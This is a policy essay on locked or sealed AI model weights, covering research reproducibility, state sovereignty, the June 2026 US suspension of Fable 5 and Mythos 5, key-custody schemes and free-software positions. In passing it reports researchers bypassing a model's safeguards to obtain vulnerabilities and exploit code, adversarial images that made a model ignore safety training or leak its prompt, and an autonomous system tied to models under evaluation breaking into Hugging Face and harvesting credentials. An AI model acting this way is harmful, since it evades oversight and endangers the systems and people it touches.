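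Some research is also unwelcome to the developer. One team in the CSET sample used a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. These attacks could make the model state falsehoods, ignore its safety training or reveal information from its prompt. A developer that approves each experiment could refuse such work as too dangerous, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was really concerned about the danger or wanted to avoid embarrassment.

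### Keeping the model that a paper used

All of these arrangements assume that the model will still be available when somebody wants to check a result, and that the tools around it won't have changed. Miller and colleagues report that OpenAI altered its fine-tuning API twice during their project and cut the data limit from 1 GB to 512 MB, so a study that had used 800 MB would exceed the new limit.

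The standard example of a sudden withdrawal is Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. In March 2023, OpenAI told users that it would end access within days. Researchers had built many studies on the model and objected, and OpenAI agreed to keep it available through its programme for researchers. Work in progress could continue, but only people OpenAI admitted to the programme could repeat the studies, and only while OpenAI kept the model running.

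Developers have since begun to make promises about old models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to keep those models available to users. That would be much harder, because serving a model takes processors and staff, while storing its weights is cheap.

Preserved weights help science only if someone outside the company can run them. If a doubtful result depends on a retired model, the developer can check it with the archived weights, but a rival laboratory can do so only if the developer restores access or runs the experiment for it. The promise to preserve the weights does rule out permanent loss, so the developer could still change its access policy later.

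For the university that published a result, a sealed copy with a permanent key is better than such a promise, but a leased copy is no better than the promise. If the permanent key is stored inside one processor and that processor fails, however, the university needs the developer to authorise a replacement.

Researchers who were not involved in the original work must also be able to replicate it. A laboratory that never had a licence may want to check a ten-year-old paper, but it cannot use the first team's working copy unless that team can share the copy or give others access. With open weights, the laboratory needs only a surviving file and a machine large enough to run it.

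A developer could close part of this gap by giving a sealed copy and a permanent key to a public archive, such as a national library, that would run experiments for anyone with a serious question. The archive could still refuse people, but it would have less reason than the developer to protect a product's reputation. It would need supported hardware for decades and the right to move the model to new machines without asking the developer each time.

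To reproduce a study that fine-tunes a model, other teams need more than the original model. Under a lock, researchers could publish their data and settings, and another team with the same locked base model could repeat the training. A hospital that trained on patient records cannot publish its data, so others would need the fine-tuned model itself. The developer would then have to issue keys for the hospital's version, and the hospital would have to be confident that nobody could extract patients' details by prompting it.

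## Sovereignty and the power to switch a model off

Anyone who needs a foreign company's keys to run its model also depends on the government that company has to obey. Most hospitals and universities can ignore this on an ordinary day, but a defence ministry or a central bank cannot. An industry letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 cites greater control over the technology people rely on as a reason to support open-weight models. How much of that control a locked model gives depends on what kind of control a state wants.

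### Four parts of sovereignty

Sovereignty over an AI model has four parts:

- data location, meaning where prompts and records go for processing;
- continuity, meaning whether the service continues when another state wants it to stop;
- rules of use, meaning who decides what the model will and won't do;
- adaptation, meaning who may change the model.

An opinion piece in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah (2026) gives a similar list that includes where models run, how data flows, who holds the weights and which country's laws apply. The table shows how different arrangements affect the four parts.

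| | Hosted abroad | Sealed, on a lease | Sealed, permanent key | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data stays with the user | No | Yes, if the software sends no reports | Yes, if the software sends no reports | Yes |
| Service continues if another state objects | No | Until the lease ends | Yes, while the hardware lasts | Yes |
| User sets the rules of use | No | Only within the sealed limits | Only within the sealed limits | Yes, apart from legal limits in the licence |
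| User may adapt the model | If the provider offers it | If the developer approves the software | If the developer approves the software | Yes |

A lock can therefore let a state keep its data where it chooses, but it removes most of the state's control over how the model may be used and adapted, even if the key never expires. If the developer can also revoke the model, the state loses assurance that it can keep running it. A state that bought a locked model that could not be revoked could run it through any diplomatic crisis, but only under the developer's rules.

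Revocation also makes adaptation riskier. Daily Sabah argues that when an institution fine-tunes a model on its own documents and workflows, the weights store knowledge that staff built up over years and that nobody can buy. If a foreign developer controls the key to those weights and it expires, the institution would lose what it added to the model as well as the model itself.

Open weights guarantee a state access to the version it already has, but no state can compel a foreign developer to publish the next one.

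### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a hosted model can become unavailable. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

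Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive citing national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, explains that the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

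Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The law firm calls the directive the first known US use of export control powers on a particular frontier model. It also warns American companies that letting a foreign employee use a controlled model could count as an export, even through an internal tool that calls the model in the background.

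The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic tested other models and reported that many less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, though it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

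The government lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again (about 100, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026)). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* gives the same dates for the ban, its withdrawal and the return of service. The controls lasted 18 days, and most users lost access to the models for about 19.

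Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. A bank in Ankara or São Paulo that used Fable 5 had no part in the negotiations between Anthropic and the American government that led to it losing the service and later getting it back with new restrictions.

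### The same order under a lease

Suppose Anthropic had instead supplied the model as a sealed download with a 30-day lease. How much service customers would have lost depends on several assumptions:

- the order stops renewals but cannot reach copies that are already running;
- customers are not legally bound to stop using those copies;
- each machine renews only when its lease expires, and expiry dates are spread evenly over the 30 days;
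- renewals start again as soon as the controls end.

Let $D$ be the length of the suspension in days and $L$ the length of the lease, with $D \leq L$. A customer with $T$ days left loses $D - T$ days if $T$ is less than $D$, and otherwise loses nothing. The share of customers who notice nothing is

$$\frac{L-D}{L} = \frac{30-18}{30} = 40\%,$$

and the average loss across all customers is

$$\frac{D^2}{2L} = \frac{18^2}{60} = 5.4 \text{ days}.$$

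The 60% who lose service lose it for nine days on average. If renewals had not resumed until July 1, 37% would have noticed nothing and the average loss would have been six days.

With daily renewal, every connected customer would have had at least 29 days left on June 12. Only someone who had already been out of contact for more than 12 days would have lost any service. Other leases give different results for the same 18 days:

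| Lease | Unaffected, renewal at expiry | Average loss, renewal at expiry | Average loss, daily renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0% | 14.5 days | 11.5 days |
| 30 days | 40% | 5.4 days | 0 days |
| 90 days | 80% | 1.8 days | 0 days |
| 365 days | 95% | 0.4 days | 0 days |

The assumption of evenly spread expiry dates suits a model that customers have used for months, but Fable 5 was three days old when the order came. Every 30-day lease would have had at least 27 days left, so nobody would have lost service, however they renewed.

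The assumption about running copies is the weakest. The directive took effect immediately and covered all access by foreign nationals, so if the sealed software had accepted an order to stop, Anthropic would probably have had to send one. Connected customers would then have lost the model almost as fast as they actually did. A lease protects a customer from a foreign order only if the developer has no quicker way to stop the model than letting the lease expire, or if the customer's machine is offline.

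Locked weights might also have made it easier to apply the order only to foreign customers. Americans lost Fable 5 along with everyone else because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreign users. A developer that leases sealed copies to named organisations knows which ones are abroad, and could refuse to renew their leases while renewing the rest. Foreign customers would then lose access without American customers complaining alongside them.

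For the US government, all of this is a drawback of the lease. If Fable 5 had given foreign attackers a dangerous new ability, a 30-day lease would have let them keep using the model, with its old safeguards, for the whole suspension. Anthropic said on June 12 that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. If that was right, the delay would have done little harm. But if the government doubted this, it still could not have stopped the copies before the lease expired.

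### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is meant for buyers who want a frontier model inside their own borders. Help Net Security lists sovereign clouds, which keep computing within one country's legal territory, among the places where such customers want to run it. The builder of a model signs a set of conditions, and the key reaches the customer's machine in four steps:

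1. The program that will run the model asks a key broker for a challenge, a random value that works only once.
2. The main processor, and the graphics processor if the conditions require it, produce attestation that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a temporary key for the delivery.
3. The broker checks the certificates and signatures, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is fresh.
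4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that launch of that program can open it. If anything differs, it sends no key.

The builder can also withdraw access later if the conditions change. The obvious way is for any broker to refuse the next request for the key. A program that already has its key could then keep running until it restarted, unless the builder had made it check in regularly or set the key to expire. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, writes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the decision to release a key also has to survive software updates. Even an urgent patch by the host's own engineers may therefore need the builder's approval before the model will start again.

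OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files, which helps customers check that they have the published version. The public test suite is weaker evidence, because all 91 of its checks run against made-up certificates and none covers the cryptographic verification of a graphics processor. The downloadable demonstration runs the broker and the customer's program in a single ordinary process, with a placeholder key. A passing result shows that the logic works as written, but the builder still has to test the actual machine. OPAQUE's reported tests in American clouds also give little evidence of how the standard would work in a data centre run by a state that the builder's government distrusts.

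The word "sovereign" describes a host's control over its data centre much better than its control over the model. The host controls the building, the staff and the data, but the model's builder decides which software may run the model and whether the host gets the next key. A directive like the one in June could oblige the builder to refuse. Siddique told Help Net Security that the standard "protects the model from the customer", and in this case the customer is the host.

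OPAQUE's partners sometimes define sovereignty differently. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OPAQUE and TII Launch Open Standard for Verifiable AI Governance*, on the company's work with an Emirati research institute, quotes a definition of sovereignty as "the ability to verify, not trust". By that definition, a host that can check every condition and every signature is sovereign, but it could still lose the model as soon as a foreign government orders it. Verification lets the host learn exactly whom it depends on before signing the contract, but it can't keep the model running if the key stops arriving.

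The same technology could protect the host if the conditions were written to do so. A builder might sign a manifest that grants irrevocable access for ten years, with the broker on the host's own premises. The host could then rely on having access for that period, though the builder would still control the sealed software. A government offered a sovereign deployment should therefore ask who runs the broker and when a key can lapse.

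### Rules of use and the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested a different part of sovereignty. At first the company lacked a capable model that would do the work, even though it had its own servers and staff and nobody threatened to cut it off.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system that entered through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) tied the intrusion to its own models under evaluation. The security team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant sending hosted models many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because, Hugging Face wrote, they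 "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Hugging Face did not name those models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials mentioned in the log never left the company.

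Hugging Face says that an existing monitoring system, which also used a language model, flagged the attack, and that GLM-5.2 did the forensic analysis afterwards. Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) instead write that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, and Daily Sabah repeats a claim, which it attributes to Nvidia, that the model helped stop it.

Running a model locally kept Hugging Face's data private, but that alone would not have been enough to get the analysis done. If the company had run a sealed copy of Fable 5 on the same servers, with the safeguards locked in, the log would have stayed in the building, but the model would presumably have refused to read it. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and the version that returned on July 1 blocked more of them than before. That change may have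 contributed to Hugging Face's trouble two weeks later, but the company did not say which safeguard stopped it. Still, the example shows how a decision in Washington can affect a security team's work by changing what a model is allowed to do, even while the service stays up.

A developer could offer defenders a sealed version with fewer safeguards, much as Anthropic does with Mythos 5 for its partners. This would help organisations whose applications were accepted before an attack. In June, though, the US government decided which of those partners got Mythos 5 back first, and it chose American ones. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still discussing with the government wider access for domestic and international partners.

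Governments that hold ordinary weights don't have to negotiate with the developer over how they use them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the US government can run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on isolated classified systems without a relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate. Similarly, once Hugging Face had the weights on its own disk, neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government could have stopped it from using them.

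That freedom also helps attackers. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have their own capable model tested and ready before an attack. This advice is realistic only for organisations with the hardware and staff to run such a model.

### Who could hold the key

A developer that holds the key can recall a model as quickly as the lock permits. It can stop renewals within hours of discovering a flaw, but its government can also order it to stop them just as quickly. A customer abroad cannot tell beforehand whether a withdrawal will result from a flaw or a government order.

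A recipient state could control access instead. If it has the decryption key in readable form, it can decrypt the weights and then has ordinary open weights, which it may have promised not to share. Alternatively, sealed hardware could hold the decryption key while the state controls only the renewals. The weights then stay secret, and no foreign order can stop copies that are already running, but the developer can recall the model only by asking the state. A friendly government would probably agree to replace a version with a dangerous fault, but one that was misusing the model would not.

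A neutral escrow body could renew keys under published rules and refuse only on listed grounds, such as a proven theft. Software buyers sometimes make a similar arrangement for source code, in case the supplier goes out of business. But the escrow body would still be subject to the laws of the country it was in. One in Virginia would have had to obey the June directive just as Anthropic did, while one in Geneva would be subject to Swiss law and diplomacy. Recall would also take longer, because the developer would first have to convince the escrow body that one of the listed grounds applied. And if the body stored readable keys for many models, it would be an attractive target for thieves.

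*The Open-Weight Paradox* favours several parties who must agree. It would require multilateral authorisation before anyone could throttle hardware or revoke a licence, and cites a proposal for instructions that take effect only when several parties have signed them, as with the locks on some nuclear weapons. A lease complicates this, because a leased model stops unless somebody acts. Suppose $m$ out of $n$ key holders must approve each renewal. The model then stops if

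$$n - m + 1$$

of them refuse or fail to answer. For five key holders, the results are:

| Approvals needed | Refusals that stop the model | Key holders who can be unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |

If all five key holders must agree to keep the model running, any one of them can switch it off. A designer who wants a shutdown to require four of the five must let any two keep the model running. Under that arrangement, a foreign customer would have kept its service in June 2026 if two of the key holders had been outside the American government's reach and willing to renew.

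The same table shows that recall becomes harder. With two approvals needed, a developer that discovers a serious danger must persuade four separate bodies, possibly in four countries, before the lease runs out. The June order took effect the day it arrived, and Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence by then. A council of states would probably not have acted that fast. If Anthropic's account is right, a delay would have been useful in that case, but it would be a serious fault if a model were helping someone attack a power grid.

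The key holders should approve renewals by signature and leave the decryption key inside the hardware. If the decryption key were instead split among them so that any two pieces could rebuild it, two holders could collude to extract the weights.

### Stopping or running when renewal fails

A renewal can fail because somebody refused it or because nothing arrived, for example when the network is down, the developer is bankrupt, or a war has cut the cable. The sealed software cannot detect the cause, so the designer has to decide in advance what the model does when a renewal fails.

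If a model stops running when its lease expires, the key holder can disable it even on an isolated machine, after a delay of up to one lease. However, a long outage will also stop the model, and if the developer goes out of business, its customers will lose their models unless someone else can issue keys.

If a model keeps running until the developer orders it to stop, the user can avoid a shutdown by disconnecting the machine. Because no lease expires, the developer then has no way to recall the model. A hostile state or a thief with a working machine could also keep using it indefinitely.

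*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes requiring governed hardware to report at set intervals. A machine that missed a deadline would face restrictions on what it could do, but would not be shut down immediately. The paper also allows for licences that isolated hardware checks locally and renews when a connection or physical delivery is possible. An expired licence could either slow the machine or stop it.

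How well restrictions work depends on what they restrict. Slowing a model to a tenth of its speed would be a nuisance to a clinic that summarises a few dozen records a day, and a serious obstacle to somebody searching millions of lines of code for vulnerabilities. But it might not deter a patient attacker with one valuable target. Switching off only the dangerous abilities would be better, but the Hugging Face episode suggests that the software often can't separate them reliably.

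A more practical fallback might be a second model. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8, which also stayed available throughout the June suspension. A sealed package could include both models, with a short lease on the stronger one and a permanent key for the weaker one. A ministry that lost its connection or its supplier's goodwill would keep working with the older model. That model would be the only one the developer couldn't recall, and the developer would already know its risks well. But if it turned out to be more dangerous than anyone had thought, nobody could withdraw it.

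### Sovereignty through governed chips

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that poorer countries could get sovereign AI from open weights if the safeguards were in the chips.

Gomes starts by noting that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent out computing, and only 30 of those countries have regions with graphics processors. The United States and China together have 49 such regions, and the rest of the world has 52. A country without large clusters cannot train a frontier model, but it can download one that others have trained, or a smaller version that runs on conventional servers. If rich countries restrict open weights and offer nothing in their place, he expects demand to move to foreign cloud services, unsupervised informal use, or suppliers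 outside Western regulation.

Anyone with the same weights can also remove the safeguards, so he would put the controls in the hardware. New chips would log training runs above a set size and periodically report their compliance. The most capable models would run only on attested machines that prevent unauthorised copying. Regional bodies under organisations such as the African Union or Mercosur would handle verification, so that the United States and Europe did not control it alone. Public logs, expiry dates for the rules and seats for civil society would guard against abuse.

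For smaller models, governed chips would preserve more sovereignty than locked weights do, because a health ministry could read the weights, adapt them and keep its data at home. For the most capable models, the ban on copying would make the arrangement close to a locked release. In both cases, the power to interfere would move from the model to the chip. A state that bought governed chips to escape dependence on Anthropic would be accepting a control on every model it runs, including those it trained itself.

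Gomes acknowledges much of this, citing warnings that governments could use hardware controls to monitor or shut down ordinary commercial activity, and that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. Without regional institutions, he writes, poorer countries could end up with verification systems they can use but not govern. Chips made before such rules would run for years without controls. NVIDIA designs most of the relevant chips and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them, so the plan needs the consent of very few firms and of the governments they answer to.

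Gomes's evidence that restriction drives activity underground also counts against the controls he defends. One of his examples is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled NVIDIA processors between October 2024 and May 2025. Smugglers who can move chips past export controls could also supply older, ungoverned ones to buyers who want to avoid the new rules. Gomes replies that a control only needs to make evasion harder, and compares it to a door lock.

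The political obstacle is probably greater than the technical one. His plan asks the United States to share with other countries a power over computing that it now exercises alone, and that it used in June 2026 against an American company's model within three days of release. He suggests that chip makers would welcome one international standard in place of many national ones, and that governments would prefer a more precise tool than an embargo. But U.S. export controls are already fairly precise, and Washington can impose them in an afternoon without another country's vote.

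## Whether open-weight advocates would accept locked weights

People defend open weights for different reasons, so locked weights that satisfy one group may be useless to another. Free-software campaigners care about users' rights, researchers about experiments, businesses about cost and choice, and governments about independence. Others worry mainly about how few companies control advanced AI. The public documents discussed below explain what these groups want from openness, but none takes a position on revocable weights, so this section's claims about which locks each group would accept are inferences.

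### What the definitions require

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), a non-profit founded by the programmer Richard Stallman, judges software by four freedoms. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists them as the freedom to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. The definition concerns program code, but the GNU Project thinks the same arguments apply to other works of practical use.

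A sealed model would fail this test even with a permanent key, because deliberately obscured source code does not count as source code, and encrypted weights are surely no better. Allowing fine-tuning with the developer's approval wouldn't help, because a program is not free if users may make only the changes that someone else considers improvements. A lease also fails because users must be able to run the program without having to contact the developer or anyone else.

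Under the free software definition, code that arbitrarily rejects some inputs does not violate the freedom to run a program, because users can remove that code. By that reasoning, a published model that refuses some questions could still be free, but a lock would prevent users from removing the refusals.

The FSF's most relevant rule for revocable weights is its rule on revocable licences, which says the freedoms must be "permanent and irrevocable as long as you do nothing wrong". A developer could therefore cut off a customer who broke the terms, but not one whose version had a newly discovered flaw. The GNU Project also says that a free licence must not make users obey any significant export regulation as a condition of these freedoms. If Anthropic had leased out Fable 5 and enforced the June 2026 directive by refusing to renew keys, it would have imposed a condition that the FSF forbids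 in a licence.

The FSF would give little credit to a developer that offered better terms than its rivals, because it considers all nonfree schemes "equally unethical", however far each falls short of being free.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) adapted the four freedoms to AI in its Open Source AI Definition. People must be able to use a system without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. The developer has to provide the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight models don't meet the data requirement, so the definition excludes them along with locked models. OpenForum Europe, which welcomed the definition, insists that open source "is not a gradient, it is a binary", so a locked model that came close to meeting the definition would still not count as open source.

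Microsoft's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) uses a looser test. It describes open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure", which doesn't require developers to release training data. The description doesn't mention keeping or sharing the weights, though the signatories later acknowledge that developers can't control weights after release. A sealed model that anyone could download would meet the requirements for downloading and running, but not those for inspection and free modification.

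### Who signed the letter

Because the list of signatories kept growing, reports disagree about whether OpenAI signed Nvidia's letter. The July 24 version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) correctly reported that day that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. TechRadar published *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* a day later. By August 3, Microsoft's list had more than 270 names, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic, the FSF or the OSI.

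OpenAI signed the letter, which asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models but doesn't ask any company to release one. Its signature therefore doesn't mean that it wants to publish its best models. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models.

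Several signatories also have a commercial interest in locks. NVIDIA and Dell make hardware for sealed models, and Google already offers Gemini in sealed form. These companies evidently accept locks as products, but they would probably object if a government required locks on models that developers wanted to publish, because the letter opposes that kind of restriction.

### What the other groups want

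According to the letter, open weights help researchers because many people can examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, complained in November 2025 that many American laboratories were releasing smaller models under more restrictive licences, with "far more muted impact". If licence terms already discourage use, a lock would probably discourage it more. A researcher who tests a model's behaviour could accept a sealed copy with a permanent key, and one who studies its internals might accept the same copy if it had a good audit interface. Neither arrangement would help someone who wants to publish a modified model, as many teams in the CSET sample did.

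Businesses want to control their data, adapt the model, avoid being "locked into a single provider", and avoid paying frontier prices for every task. A permanent key with guaranteed fine-tuning would give them most of the control but not the savings. When weights are public, any cloud company can run the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The developer of a locked model can charge whatever customers will pay. Businesses might still accept a lock if the model were good enough, and they are the group a developer could most easily persuade.

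Governments that seek independence have a harder choice. Fortune (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, China's president, has argued against restrictions in much the same language as the American letter. A foreign lease would not give a government independence. A permanent key might be acceptable for ordinary office work, but less so for defence, where a ministry may need to change what the model refuses to do. Gomes's plan for governed chips shows that a defender of open weights can accept something close to a lock, but one adviser's plan is weak evidence of what any government would agree to.

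People who fear concentrated power object more to the small number of key holders than to encryption. The letter's signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers. A lease maintains that dependence. With a permanent key, the developer can no longer stop the model but still sets the sealed rules.

The table gives the likely reaction of each group. All of it is inference from the positions above.

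| Group | Sealed, on a lease | Sealed, permanent key | What would matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-software and open-source bodies | Reject | Reject | Readable weights |
| Researchers | Mostly reject | Accept for some experiments | Freedom to publish modified models |
| Businesses | Accept if the lease is long and the price low | Often accept | Price and fine-tuning |
| Governments seeking independence | Reject, unless they share control of renewals | Accept for some uses | Control over the rules of use |
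| People who fear concentrated power | Reject | Accept reluctantly, if at all | Several independent suppliers |

### The TiVo recorders

Free-software developers have already argued about a product with open code and locked hardware, TiVo's digital video recorder. It ran Linux, an operating system kernel under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2). The licence lets anyone copy and change a program, but a company that distributes it must supply the source code. By the usual account, TiVo published its source code but built recorders that would not run modified versions. Stallman called this "tivoization".

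Kühn (2021), in *"Tivoization" & Your Right to Install Under Copyleft & GPL*, gives a different account of the TiVo dispute. He led the FSF's enforcement action against TiVo, which began in 2002. By his account, TiVo supplied the missing installation instructions, and people reinstalled Linux on their recorders. The dispute came from a later design, the Series 3 of 2006. If an owner installed a modified kernel, TiVo's proprietary application stopped working, which left the owner with a small computer with video equipment attached. Stallman considered this illegitimate, but Kühn thought it was tolerable and perhaps even useful, because it gave owners a reason to install a free replacement.

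Version 3 of the licence (GPLv3), published in June 2007, contains Stallman's answer. The GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* explains that a distributor must provide whatever someone needs to install modified software on the device, including any necessary cryptographic keys. Companies may still use keys for other purposes, such as proving that a download is genuine. When Kühn asked in 2012 whether the clause also meant that the proprietary software had to keep working, Stallman replied, "Absolutely." As published, the clause covers consumer products but not equipment sold to businesses, so even a faithful copy of it for AI models would leave out most hospitals, banks and ministries.

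Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected the clause while it was still a draft. Barr reproduces his posts in *Torvalds versus GPLv3 DRM restrictions*. Torvalds argued that programmers had a moral right to set terms for their software but not for other people's hardware. He said anyone who disliked a closed recorder could refuse to buy it, or take the code and run it on another machine. He also defended signatures as good security, since a computer that accepts only signed software is harder to attack.

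Ten Linux maintainers objected on similar grounds in *The Dangers and Problems with GPLv3* (Bottomley, Chehab et al., 2006). They called media companies' use of such locks "deeply disturbing" but would not accept a licence that restricted how people used the software. They also thought the FSF's drafts kept restricting harmless uses of encryption.

Linux stayed with GPLv2. Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, argues that a stricter licence might have driven away much of the industry built around Linux, along with the companies that pay for its development. The code is now nearly everywhere, often on devices whose owners can't change it. Corbet also reports that in late 2025 a judge ruled, in a case against the television maker Vizio, that GPLv2 does not require device makers to provide the materials needed to reinstall modified software and have the device "continue to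 function properly".

Torvalds's position supports locked weights less than it appears to, because his main argument depends on TiVo owners having the source code and being able to use it elsewhere. Someone with sealed weights has no readable copy to take to another machine. The closer parallel to TiVo would be a phone that ran only signed versions of a model whose weights anyone could download. Torvalds would presumably tolerate that phone, but we can't infer much from that about his view of a model with no readable copy.

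The legal position also differs, because TiVo used other people's code and had to follow their terms, while a developer that trains its own model has no obligation to give anyone a readable copy. A clause like the one in GPLv3 could restrain only a company that sold someone else's openly licensed weights in sealed form. Even then, courts would first have to decide whether copyright covers weights.

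The reasons for the lock may also differ. A modified recorder could threaten television companies' revenue, while a modified model might help someone attack a hospital. The FSF's argument that owners should control their own machines is strongest when the owner bears most of the consequences.

In discussing the Vizio dispute, Corbet mentions a compromise in Google's Chromebook laptops, which can run either locked, with every feature, or in a developer mode that accepts the owner's software but loses some features. A model developer could offer a similar compromise by supplying a locked strong model together with readable weights for a weaker one, which people could change and publish as they liked. A single model couldn't have quite the same switch, because a mode that revealed its weights would end the lock permanently.

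### Who gets a say

Advocates argue that whoever holds the key keeps control, however generous the terms. This is true of a lease, and a customer who depends on renewals also has little leverage when the price rises. It is less true of a permanent key, which leaves the developer in control of little except the sealed rules. The developer cannot raise the price of a copy it has already delivered or tighten the rules on an isolated machine. Its control over the sealed rules is still real power, but much less than a hosted provider has.

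Having several suppliers reduces the danger further, unless they are all in the same country. If a ministry uses sealed models from ten American companies, all ten must obey the same export authority.

Shevlane replies to the advocates that open release gives people freedom to use a technology but no say over how others use it. If someone uses an open image model to make sexual pictures of a classmate, the right to download and modify the same model doesn't help the classmate. Shevlane is right that freedom for users is not the same as public control, and people who never use a model can have the most to lose from it.

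But the classmate has no say over a locked model either, unless the key holder answers to people like her. A company might forbid such pictures out of decency or fear of lawsuits, and it might later change its mind. Shevlane's reply therefore supports giving the public some authority over access, through a regulator or a court, more than it supports a privately held key. The reply is also strongest where a model's use can hurt strangers. A say over other people's use hardly matters when a hospital wants to fine-tune a model to summarise discharge letters.

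The two sides disagree partly because advocates worry that a company or government will cut users off, while Shevlane worries that users will harm other people. A lock with a permanent key and narrow sealed rules protects users fairly well against being cut off, but it protects other people only against misuse that the developer foresaw.

### Two baselines

Whether locking a model's weights is a gain or a loss depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If OpenAI had sealed gpt-oss instead of publishing its weights, everyone would have had fewer permissions. Gemini was a hosted model, so Cirrascale's sealed version gives its customers something they did not have before.

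| Permission | Lock replaces open weights | Lock replaces hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Loss, only partly repaired by an audit interface | Gain if there is an audit interface, otherwise little change |
| Modify | Loss of every unapproved change | Gain if users can fine-tune without uploading their data |
| Run privately and offline | Private use survives; offline use may have a time limit | Gain |
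| Keep | Loss under a lease; smaller loss with a permanent key | Small gain under a lease; large gain with a permanent key |
| Share | Loss | No change |

The gains in the last column go only to people who can obtain and run a copy. A student who uses a free chatbot on a phone would gain nothing from a sealed model that needs an expensive server, and would be worse off if the developer closed the hosted service. So advocates would do best to compare hosted access alone with hosted access plus the option of a sealed copy.

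A more strategic worry is that good locks could lead developers to seal models they would otherwise have released openly. For example, suppose eight of ten developers would host their models and two would publish the weights, but all ten decide to seal their models once good locks exist. This is an improvement for eight models and a loss for two. The public could still easily be worse off overall, because the two open models would have been available to anyone, including people no developer would have approved, and would have given every customer of the other eight developers an alternative.

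A developer's claim that it would never have published a model's weights without a lock is also hard to check. The developer's record is better evidence. A locked release is probably a gain if the company has always hosted its models, but it deserves more suspicion if the company used to publish weights. Advocates can reasonably welcome a locked release in the first case without agreeing that locks should become normal.

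### Terms that might win consent

The most attractive concession would probably be scheduled unlocking, a promise to publish readable weights on a set date or after a set event. Some software companies already use licences that turn into open-source licences after a few years. A simple model shows what the promise is worth. Suppose another developer will publish an equally capable model $g$ months from now, and the locked model opens after $u$ months. The public then gets open weights of that capability earlier by

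$$\max(0,\ g-u)$$

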